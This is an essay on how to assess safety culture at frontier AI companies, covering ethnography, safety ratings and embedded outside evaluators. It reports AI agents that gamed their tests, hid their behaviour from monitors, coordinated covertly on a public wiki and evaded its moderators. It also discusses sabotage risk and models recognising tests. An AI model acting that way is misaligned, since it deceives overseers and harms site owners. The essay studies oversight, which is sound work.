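Huising later compared two groups of safety specialists at a university. The health physicists, who oversaw radioactive materials, still did menial work in the laboratories, such as checking for contamination and dealing with waste. The biosafety officers had passed most of this work to others so they could concentrate on expert advice. Researchers tended to do what the health physicists asked and to ignore the biosafety officers. The health physicists' routine visits let them see problems early and got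 researchers used to having them around. If AI companies are similar, a safety team that only reviews finished documents will know less than one that helps run the tests, and will find it harder to get anyone to listen.

### What exists on AI companies

Yung-Hsuan Wu's *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024) makes the most direct proposal for using this method to audit AI developers. Software already logs every change that programmers make to their code. Wu suggests that a social scientist in the laboratory should also keep an "ethnographic audit trail" of why the developers made their decisions, who influenced them and which alternatives they dropped.

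He objects that current ethics audits start too late and work from a fixed list. The auditors of the drug company AstraZeneca, for example, turned its published principle of fairness into two statements they could check, then looked for evidence in interviews and documents. Such an audit can easily miss risks that are not on the list. It also relies on the tidy accounts people give after they have made their choices.

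Wu based the proposal on fieldwork from October to December 2023 in the small AI laboratory of a Swiss-Maltese foundation. He made two trips to its office in Belgrade and joined other meetings online. The laboratory was building a system to summarise diplomatic conferences. Wu watched a linguist, a debater and a reporter each change the laboratory's idea of a good summary. The reporter, who had covered the same event for years, wanted to know only what was new.

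The laboratory's manager worried that the system's chatbot might find a remark by Donald Trump and present it as American policy, regardless of whether he was president when he made it. The manager treated this as a performance problem. Wu points out that it was also an ethical problem, since a user could be misled about a country's position. This observation is useful because an auditor who searched the laboratory's records for ethical concerns would have missed this problem. Wu's broader claim, that every technical decision is also an ethical one, is less useful to an auditor who has to choose which of a thousand decisions to examine.

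Wu acknowledges that nobody has yet tested such an audit trail at an AI developer. His site was also very different from a frontier developer, and he was a paid intern there, although he did the research independently for his master's thesis.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a long, independent ethnography of safety work inside a frontier developer. The anthropologist Spencer Kaplan may come closest. His project began with a 2024 grant to study how AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area think about humanity's future (Wenner-Gren Foundation, *Spencer Marc Kaplan*). He is now writing an ethnography that draws on time in a startup and an "AI safety lab", according to the Social Media Collective's *Introducing our 2026 Interns!* (2026), which names neither. One of his themes is that people who build the most capable systems often describe them as beyond comprehension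 and control (Institute for Public Knowledge, *Spencer Kaplan*).

Others have studied the community around the companies. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who observed the AI safety community's online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close networks that relied heavily on trust and reputation, and a risk that members would come to think alike. These findings matter for choosing evaluators, many of whom belong to that community, but they reveal little about how a company decides to launch a model.

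The journalist Jasmine Sun calls her work an "anthropology of disruption". She goes to the AI industry's parties and conferences, and has asked researchers at frontier developers for hour-long off-the-record conversations. In June 2026, Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that she asks these researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all had no idea, and most expected many jobs to disappear within a few years. A few influential people in the field told her they didn't care whether humans stay in control, or would even prefer AIs to take over. She does not think this view is common inside the companies.

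Sun's conversations are good evidence of what some researchers will admit in private, but nobody else can check them, and some of the people she spoke to were friends or acquaintances. She also learns what they believe without seeing what they do just before a launch.

The lack of fieldwork is typical of AI safety research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analysed 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. About 94 percent relied on automated metrics, while roughly 1 percent studied people and 0.4 percent audited a system. Nearly all the papers came from machine-learning and language-processing venues, where anthropologists are unlikely to publish, so the true share of research on people is probably somewhat higher.

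### Who controls the access and the text

A company can refuse to admit an ethnographer, or admit her but keep her out of important meetings. It may also ask to review what she writes. Frontier developers are strict even with their own researchers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI clamped down from around 2022 on what staff could publish or post online. They seem unlikely to give a visiting sociologist more freedom.

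Gusterson did without the company's permission where possible. He later recommended "polymorphous engagement", in which a fieldworker meets people in many different places and also uses documents and the press. It worked for him because Livermore is a company town where people stayed for decades. AI researchers in San Francisco are also easy to meet, as Sun's work shows, but this approach can't replace watching them at work.

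Changing names, another common safeguard, protects people much less in a study of a frontier AI company than in a study of one university among hundreds. There are so few frontier developers that any reader in the industry would guess the company from details such as the size of its safety team and the month of a launch. Colleagues would then recognise the team's manager. An ethnographer would do better to agree on the terms in writing before she starts. These could allow the company to correct errors and remove genuine trade secrets, but not to change her conclusions. She could also publish a list of the meetings she asked to attend but could not.

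Money can give the hosts influence even where no contract does. Some of the scientists Forsythe studied were also her colleagues or employers, and they read what she wrote about them. The Salk Institute paid for part of Latour's research with a special grant. Neither seems to have written a flattering book as a result, but they weren't accusing their hosts of endangering anyone.

### Adopting the hosts' views

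Fieldworkers have long worried about "going native", which means taking on the outlook of the people they study until they can no longer describe it from outside. Latour and Woolgar thought this danger outweighed the benefits of easy access and quick rapport. They tried to avoid it by treating ordinary laboratory activity as strange and refusing to assume that scientists were more rational than anyone else. It helped that Latour knew no science and spoke poor English when he arrived. Even so, Salk noted with approval that Latour's way of thinking had been "transformed by our concepts", and that he had come to see sociology biologically.

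Wu found an incentive that makes the danger worse, which he describes as a "skill-to-access" ratio. The more programming a fieldworker can do, the more the developers trust him and the more they let him see. Wu could code a little, which made him useful, and he ended up writing instructions for the summarising system based on his own experience of conferences. He thus became one of the people whose influence he was there to record. A fieldworker would need much more skill to get the same access at a frontier developer. Someone with that much skill would probably already share many of the staff's beliefs, and might well be hoping for a job.

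Ethnographers usually reply that some change of outlook is necessary, because a fieldworker who never comes to find the hosts' reasoning natural has not understood it. They use their field notes to track how far their views have moved, and rely on colleagues at home to argue with them. Gusterson's case is reassuring because, although he arrived as a critic and came to describe weapons scientists sympathetically, he still explained their confidence in a way that few of them would have chosen. Vaughan studied NASA from its archives, so she avoided the social pressure of daily contact with her subjects, but she could not ask them what a memo meant on the day they wrote it.

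A fieldworker's sympathy with the lab can also be justified. A fieldworker who stops objecting to a shortcut may have learned that it is harmless, so someone has to check whether the shortcut is safe.

### One site and slow results

Latour studied a single laboratory, and somebody else might have drawn other conclusions from it. The sociologist Nick Tilley read *Laboratory Life* as support for Karl Popper's theory that science advances by trying to refute claims, nearly the opposite of what Latour and his co-author, Steve Woolgar, intended. They conceded in 1986 that their evidence could not rule out Tilley's reading. By then they also thought that a laboratory should not be studied as an isolated unit.

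A single case can still show that something is possible. At the plants Bourrier studied, skilled crews sometimes broke rules because the rules were slow to change, though nobody knows how common this is. Comparing cases makes such findings stronger, and the cases can come from one organisation. Silbey and Huising compared laboratories within one university, and a fieldworker at an AI company could compare two teams that work under the same safety policy. Such a comparison would be useful in any case, since Vendrov describes today's Anthropic as a massive organisation with many silos and says he has very little idea what is happening there overall.

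Time is the more serious difficulty. Latour and Woolgar published two years after their fieldwork ended, and Gusterson's book appeared about seven years after he left Livermore. A developer may release several models in the time it takes to write one chapter. Ethnographers can answer that they study habits, which last longer than products, and NASA did repeat its mistakes under different managers 17 years later. But NASA was a mature agency, and an AI company that has multiplied its staff since the fieldwork began may have replaced many of its habits too. A board deciding whether to release a model next month also needs findings before an ethnographer could publish them.

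### Shorter, repeated and shared fieldwork

Fieldwork can take less than two years. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) draws on 12 weeks that a researcher spent as a member of a team building a product on a language model with help from teaching experts. In that time, the researcher could follow how the developers and experts negotiated what counted as good performance. Gamwell and Surles (2026) include "agile ethnography" among the experiments they recommend to business anthropologists, whose discipline has to adapt to AI.

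Twelve weeks is too short to see a standard slip, though. A fieldworker who watches one launch may see a team accept a worrying result for what sound like good reasons. She needs to be there for the next launch to find out whether the team now treats that result as normal. The carrier researchers found a reasonable compromise by returning for short trips over several years. Between trips they could talk to people who did not live on a ship, and when they returned they could notice what had changed. An AI company could offer the same arrangement around its launches. The fieldworker could give the board a short memo after each visit and take as long as she needed to write the academic book.

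Working in a team might also guard against going native, because one fieldworker may be won over more slowly than the other. But two fieldworkers who share an office may persuade each other. To test this, Silbey designed a study in *What Is the Place of Safety in Science?* in which fieldworkers would observe safety in university laboratories alone, in collaboration or in a team. She would then compare how accurately they described what went on and how well they explained it. At an AI company, one fieldworker could stay through two launches while a second came only for the final weeks of each, and both could write up their notes before discussing them. They could then ask staff about any practice that only the second fieldworker had recorded.

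## Judging a company from its public record

An ethnographer needs a company's permission to watch its staff, but anyone can read what the company publishes. An outsider starts by collecting the company's policies, its reports on new models, its answers to questions, and news of incidents. She scores this material against a list of indicators, which are specific things a careful company would have or do, such as an anonymous channel for complaints. She combines the scores into a grade.

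Two nonprofits have done this on a large scale. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on everything it can find out about them. SaferAI, which specialises in risk management, rates only their safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. The two nonprofits reached very different verdicts on how staff at Elon Musk's xAI can raise concerns.

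### The AI Safety Index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to governance. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent every company a questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied.

Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains they knew best. They worked from written descriptions of what each grade meant, but decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain results. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers behind a C agreed or gave widely different grades.

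| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 |
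| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) | F | 0.5 |

Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Some of the movement means little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the value of a C+, and the report lists its grade as C in one place and C+ in another. The institute also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use, so the overall grades are not strictly comparable. The reviewers' main complaint about the leading companies was more substantial. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

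### What the Index measures about culture

The Index has no grade for safety culture, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue culture. The closest indicator is "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", one of four in the governance domain. The other three cover the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, and how good that policy is. A company could therefore get a high governance grade mostly for having a well-designed board.

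The institute's staff scored the whistleblowing policies on 29 features, each from 0 to 10, giving a 0 wherever they found no information. One question was which forms of retaliation each policy explicitly prohibits. OpenAI received full marks on that feature even though it objected to the wording. It replied that its policy forbids retaliation and that the law already counts dismissal and demotion as retaliation.

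All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their whistleblowing system works. To score well, a company would have to track what happened to each report, how long investigations took and how often whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Those figures would be much better evidence of culture than the policy itself.

The reporting-culture indicator is supposed to measure conduct. The institute describes best practice as running an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The reviewers received no such survey for any of the nine companies, so they had to rely mainly on news reports and court cases.

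These cases sometimes show a gap between policy and practice. Meta's whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well, but the company obtained an emergency ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging Meta, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The reviewers marked Meta down for this.

Other cases are harder to interpret. The evidence on Google includes a saleswoman's allegation that the company retaliated against her for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. A judge later dismissed all her claims. Even if she had won, the case would have shown little about how Google treats an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe.

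For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the institute found no reports of retaliation. Some reviewers thought this left them nothing to evaluate, while others gave the companies some credit for it. The first group had the better argument, because a company whose staff are too frightened to talk would have an equally clean record, and China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers. The institute also counts a lack of leaks in a company's favour, reasoning that staff leak less when managers deal with their concerns, but fear also makes staff less likely to leak.

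### How xAI earned high marks for culture

The framework ratings come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, working at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention, 50 percent on one it addresses moderately, and 75 percent on one it addresses "with substantial detail". Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, then two others checked the results for consistency.

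Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18 percent. xAI scored 16 percent overall but 58 percent for culture, compared with OpenAI's 20 percent. The culture score averages three criteria, and the researchers published the sentences they used to score each one.

| Criterion | xAI's score | What xAI's framework contains |
|---|---|---|
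| Tone from the top | 50% | A statement that xAI "seriously considers safety and security", and some warnings about the dangers of AI |
| Risk culture | 50% | One line about surveying employees on their views of future developments in AI |
| Speak-up culture | 75% | One sentence allowing anonymous reports that xAI is not following its framework, with protection from retaliation, and another on protections for staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats |

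The survey is weak evidence of a risk culture. Its examples are about how capable AI will become and how well models will do on benchmarks, not about whether staff feel rushed or ignored. It also appears in a list of things that xAI "may publish", so the company has not clearly promised to carry it out. For speak-up culture, Stelling and colleagues called the text "fairly light on details", which seems inconsistent with a score that is supposed to mean substantial detail. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and other raters might disagree.

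These scores hardly affected xAI's total, since culture makes up a tenth of the governance score and governance a quarter of the total. But someone who saw only the culture scores would conclude that xAI's culture is much healthier than OpenAI's. The Future of Life Institute came close to the opposite conclusion, giving xAI's whistleblowing arrangements 1.0 out of 10 and OpenAI's 5.4.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group read. OpenAI's framework mentions a separate policy on raising concerns but does not repeat that policy's promise not to retaliate. The Future of Life Institute read the policy and gave it full marks for prohibiting retaliation. Stelling and colleagues read only the framework and gave OpenAI 25 percent for speak-up culture. They limited themselves to frameworks partly because companies that publish more would otherwise have an advantage. That is a reasonable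 way to compare documents, but the score is a poor guide to what happens to an employee who complains.

### What a written promise is worth

A score of 75 percent for speak-up culture shows that xAI has made a written promise. The promise has some value because an employee who suffers retaliation can point to it, and journalists can ask whether the company kept it. It may also be enforceable under SB 53, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The score does not show whether anyone has used the anonymous channel or what happened to those who did.

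xAI's record gives reason for doubt. According to Stelling and colleagues, it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, despite having committed to share evaluation results. An earlier draft of its framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks. The final version, published the next month, left those limits out.

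A company can also lose marks by being candid. The raters gave OpenAI 10 percent for risk culture, and one reason they cited was that OpenAI had written in its framework's list of changes that it would give safety drills a lower priority. It planned to test its safeguards continuously instead. A company that had never mentioned drills, or had quietly stopped holding them, would have given the raters no such statement to object to.

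Companies can also learn what raters want. Stelling and colleagues publish a suggestion for raising each low score, and calculate that a company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. They present this as evidence that the industry could do much better with measures it already knows. That is fair if companies act on the commitments, but a capable policy writer could produce most of the same text in a few weeks without anyone at the company working differently. The researchers themselves warn that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

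SaferAI's own work shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has improved or only learned the rubric. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 then came third with 24 percent and scored 90 for speak-up culture. It may have followed good advice, or it may simply have known what the raters would look for, and its framework would look the same in both cases.

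Both sets of raters acknowledge that a company's public record may not reflect its practices. Stelling and colleagues write that they may underrate companies that have good habits but little paperwork, and overrate companies that write well but don't follow through. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot easily distinguish a company that discloses little from one that does little, and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

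### What outsiders are well placed to see

Outsiders can compare companies, which few employees can do from experience. Jacob Coxon had worked at two frontier developers, whereas the framework researchers compared documents from twelve companies. They found that only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for overseeing these risks. An employee elsewhere might not notice that her company lacks such an executive, because nobody there has ever held the job.

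Outsiders can also compare a company's safety policies with earlier versions. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions, but a later version replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. As with NASA's O-ring reviews, the drift is visible only to someone who reads the versions in order. Anthropic, by contrast, published a long explanation when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so outsiders can at least dispute its reasons.

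Questionnaires can reveal facts that companies had not advertised. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of its model had finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Anyone who looked only at the public launch would have thought the tests came first.

Outside critics also have no job or shares to lose, and they do not need a company's permission to continue. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who sits on the Index's panel, has argued that evaluators who work with a company's consent must worry about staying on good terms with it. But critics who are independent of companies can still favor particular policies. One of the Index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still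 listen carefully to its engineers.

### The German wiki

Outsiders sometimes discover things that a company knows and has not disclosed. In September 2026 the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the agents had used the wiki as a message board for about two months, exchanging tips on cheating in the tests that OpenAI was giving them and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI.

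The first person known to have noticed the agents' activity was a volunteer. According to programmer Simon Willison's summary of the researchers' timeline, the agents began posting links on the wiki on 24 May, and a moderator started cleaning up the spam on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in a single week. In response to a moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, except for a brief burst in early July.

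The Nightingale researchers noticed that the activity ended abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. They inferred that OpenAI staff had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September, more than two months later. By then, two members of Congress had asked whether the company knew of any incidents similar to one it had disclosed in July, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of them, Pat Ryan, said OpenAI had refused to answer.

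In its public statement, OpenAI called the wiki episode misalignment similar to other cases it had disclosed, and pointed out that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents. It promised to publish its own reporting framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes outside volunteers who continued to find others.

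This was a success for people with no access to the company. The edits were public, so anyone could check them, and OpenAI could not dismiss the researchers as disgruntled former staff. Rating the company's documents would not have uncovered the episode. Evidence collection for the Index closed on 3 June, the day after the moderator first noticed the spam, so OpenAI's B- for information sharing could not reflect it.

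The edits revealed much less about OpenAI's culture than about its agents, because they could not show who at the company knew or why it kept quiet. That evidence came from unnamed employees, who told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them not to talk. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. Without the employees' accounts, an outsider could have suspected a cover-up but could not have ruled out that OpenAI had stopped the agents without understanding what they had done.

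The discovery also depended on where the agents happened to write. Nolan reports that in the Hugging Face incident they coordinated in much the same way but used one of OpenAI's own file-sharing services as their message board, where no volunteer could have read their messages.

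## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In late July 2026, METR set out the questions an outside inquiry into an incident like the Hugging Face attack should answer, the access it might need and how it should share its findings. METR later published a brief independent investigation of how the agents in that attack behaved, reasoned and worked together.

An evaluator who investigates the agents can establish what they did and perhaps why. To find out how the company's staff handled the incident, the evaluator also has to question the staff and read what they wrote at the time. Until late 2025, AI companies gave outsiders very little such access. Over the following year, the companies let a few evaluators read confidential reports, interview employees and eventually work in their offices.

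### From finished models to confidential reports

Outside evaluators began by testing models that were more or less finished. A company gives them access to a new model shortly before its launch, they set it tasks, and they publish a summary of how it did. METR still does this, and in 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These tests reveal little about the company, because a model can pass with the same scores whether its developers were careful or lucky. The tests also come late. In January 2025 METR argued that testing just before a launch is not an adequate way to manage the risk, because a model can be dangerous before its public release.

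Evaluators then began to examine the companies' own reasoning. In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft risk report to review, and several more reviews followed. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies allowed more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier projects of this kind.

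Another reviewer besides METR was SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, which examined the conclusions on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. SecureBio agreed with the company's estimates of the risk. Anthropic had the right to block SecureBio's review or redact parts of it.

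Outsiders whom Anthropic and OpenAI allowed to test their internal monitoring of AI agents found gaps at both companies.

### What confidential access added to one review

The first of these reviews is the easiest to follow step by step, because METR described its process in an appendix. Anthropic's report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It considered nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It based its argument mainly on the claims that the models were unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

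METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the confidential documents that Anthropic gave METR, including the unredacted report, samples of test data, and a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR could also talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about its tests of an early version of Opus 4.

METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked the company to confirm or correct each one. Several were about the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers watch this text for signs of bad intentions. But if training punishes a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to stop writing it down while still having it. METR therefore asked how much such pressure Anthropic's training had put on the models' reasoning.

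Anthropic first replied that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR did not find the mistake itself, and could not have done so without the training records. Anthropic's staff had those records but had apparently not checked them closely enough until METR asked. This is as clear as any published case of an outside evaluator helping an AI company find something it had missed.

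METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what individual employees believed. It asked Anthropic to show staff the completed checklist, so that anyone who saw an error could object, and asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person, whose beliefs did not differ substantially from the company's answers. The method was good, but one interview is very little evidence about a company that size.

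METR had to take Anthropic's word for some answers. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. When METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. METR staff publicly acknowledged that their methods would not be reliable against a developer trying to game the review.

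METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but disagreed with parts of the argument. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues.

The main disagreement was over whether a model has to put a bad intention into words before acting on it. Anthropic reasoned that a model with hidden motives would have to plan how to hide them, and that it could not do this without leaving traces in its written reasoning. METR thought training could make the concealment a habit, much as a person can learn to avoid a subject without deciding to. For the same reason, METR doubted Anthropic could rule out that Opus 4 had recognised some of its safety tests as tests and behaved better in them.

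Another disagreement concerned Anthropic more than the model. The company had rated how complex a model's actions would have to be to sabotage safety research or poison training data, but had not explained how it arrived at the ratings. METR pointed out that the required complexity probably depends on the company's precautions. If it took none, even a fairly weak model might succeed. METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers. A statement that staff have found no worrying incidents is reassuring only if they looked hard for them.

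METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before publication but made no changes. METR judged the redactions in Anthropic's own report reasonable and said publicly that the report marked each one where it occurred.

### Sharper disagreements in 2026

The next reviews were more critical. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. The argument relied partly on an internal survey about the use of the model, and METR thought the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This matters more in a small survey than in a large one, and readers of the public summary could not have spotted it.

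METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been the only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A company can therefore be right about a risk even if its staff have not established why. This is a concern for safety culture because the same way of arguing could produce a wrong conclusion about the next model.

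In October 2026, METR reviewed the conclusions of Anthropic's August risk report on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It again agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. According to 春夏冬's summary, METR did not believe that the report's methods would reliably have revealed a high risk if there had been one. A real incident had also turned out to fit a type of misbehaviour that Anthropic had argued was unlikely.

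For that review, METR read the unredacted report, which contained examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. These examples led METR to think that two kinds of sabotage were more likely, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items. Anthropic had the right to block or redact this review too, but did neither.

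Another comparison between public and private text came out in November. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

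The public sentence left out the doubt, which made it more comfortable for the company, though it was not false and its writer may only have wanted to be brief. An outsider with only the public report could not have noticed the omission, and an employee who had read both versions might not have thought it worth mentioning. A reviewer is well placed to catch such omissions because comparing the two texts is part of the job.

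To make its own estimate of Anthropic's research speed, METR had staff equal to about two and a half full-time people work at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence from the study, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

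### The arrangements of 2026

By the time that study appeared, METR also had people working at Anthropic on a longer-term basis. Anthropic had promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies also refer to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

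The arrangements that followed differ a great deal. The terms given below for Anthropic come from 春夏冬 and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Those for OpenAI come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator and company | People, time and pay | Subject | Redactions and staff conversations |
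|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing; METR takes no cash from AI companies | Level of risk, incidents, and how safeguards work in practice | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories; it encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business; Anthropic pays | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Narrower information and publication rights than METR has |
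| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI may ask for redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo needs attestation or independent proof to publish what staff tell it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks; no pay, but OpenAI covers computing costs | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI may ask for redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |
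| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels. At the first level, it decides what they may see and must approve what they publish. At the second, they see more and can publish without approval. At the third, they have access close to an employee's. Only METR is at the third level so far, but 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic eventually wants several evaluators at that level, each publishing its own analysis of the company's important decisions.

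The six METR evaluators have company hardware, desks and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds only a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged advice and the architecture of its models. It says that evaluators also work with its competitors, and that a leak of its architecture would be damaging, while architecture is seldom relevant to risk. It can still share architectural details when they are relevant. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

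Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in categories the two agreed on beforehand, and it has the final say on whether something falls into one of them. METR may then state publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This safeguard is useful but limited, because if METR called a redaction unjustified, readers would have reason to be suspicious but still wouldn't know what the evidence was.

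At OpenAI, the attestation rule limits how Apollo can use interviews. If an engineer tells Apollo that a test was rushed, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. OpenAI has the rule because an employee can be mistaken about work on another team, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass its managers.

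The limit on what Transluce can publish about internal models may matter even more. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only on released models. If Dean Ball is right that companies will make their most consequential choices before any public release, the public will learn least from Transluce when the stakes are highest. The full, unredacted findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take complaints about access or redactions to the same committee. The people with formal power over OpenAI's management should therefore learn what Transluce found, even if the public doesn't.

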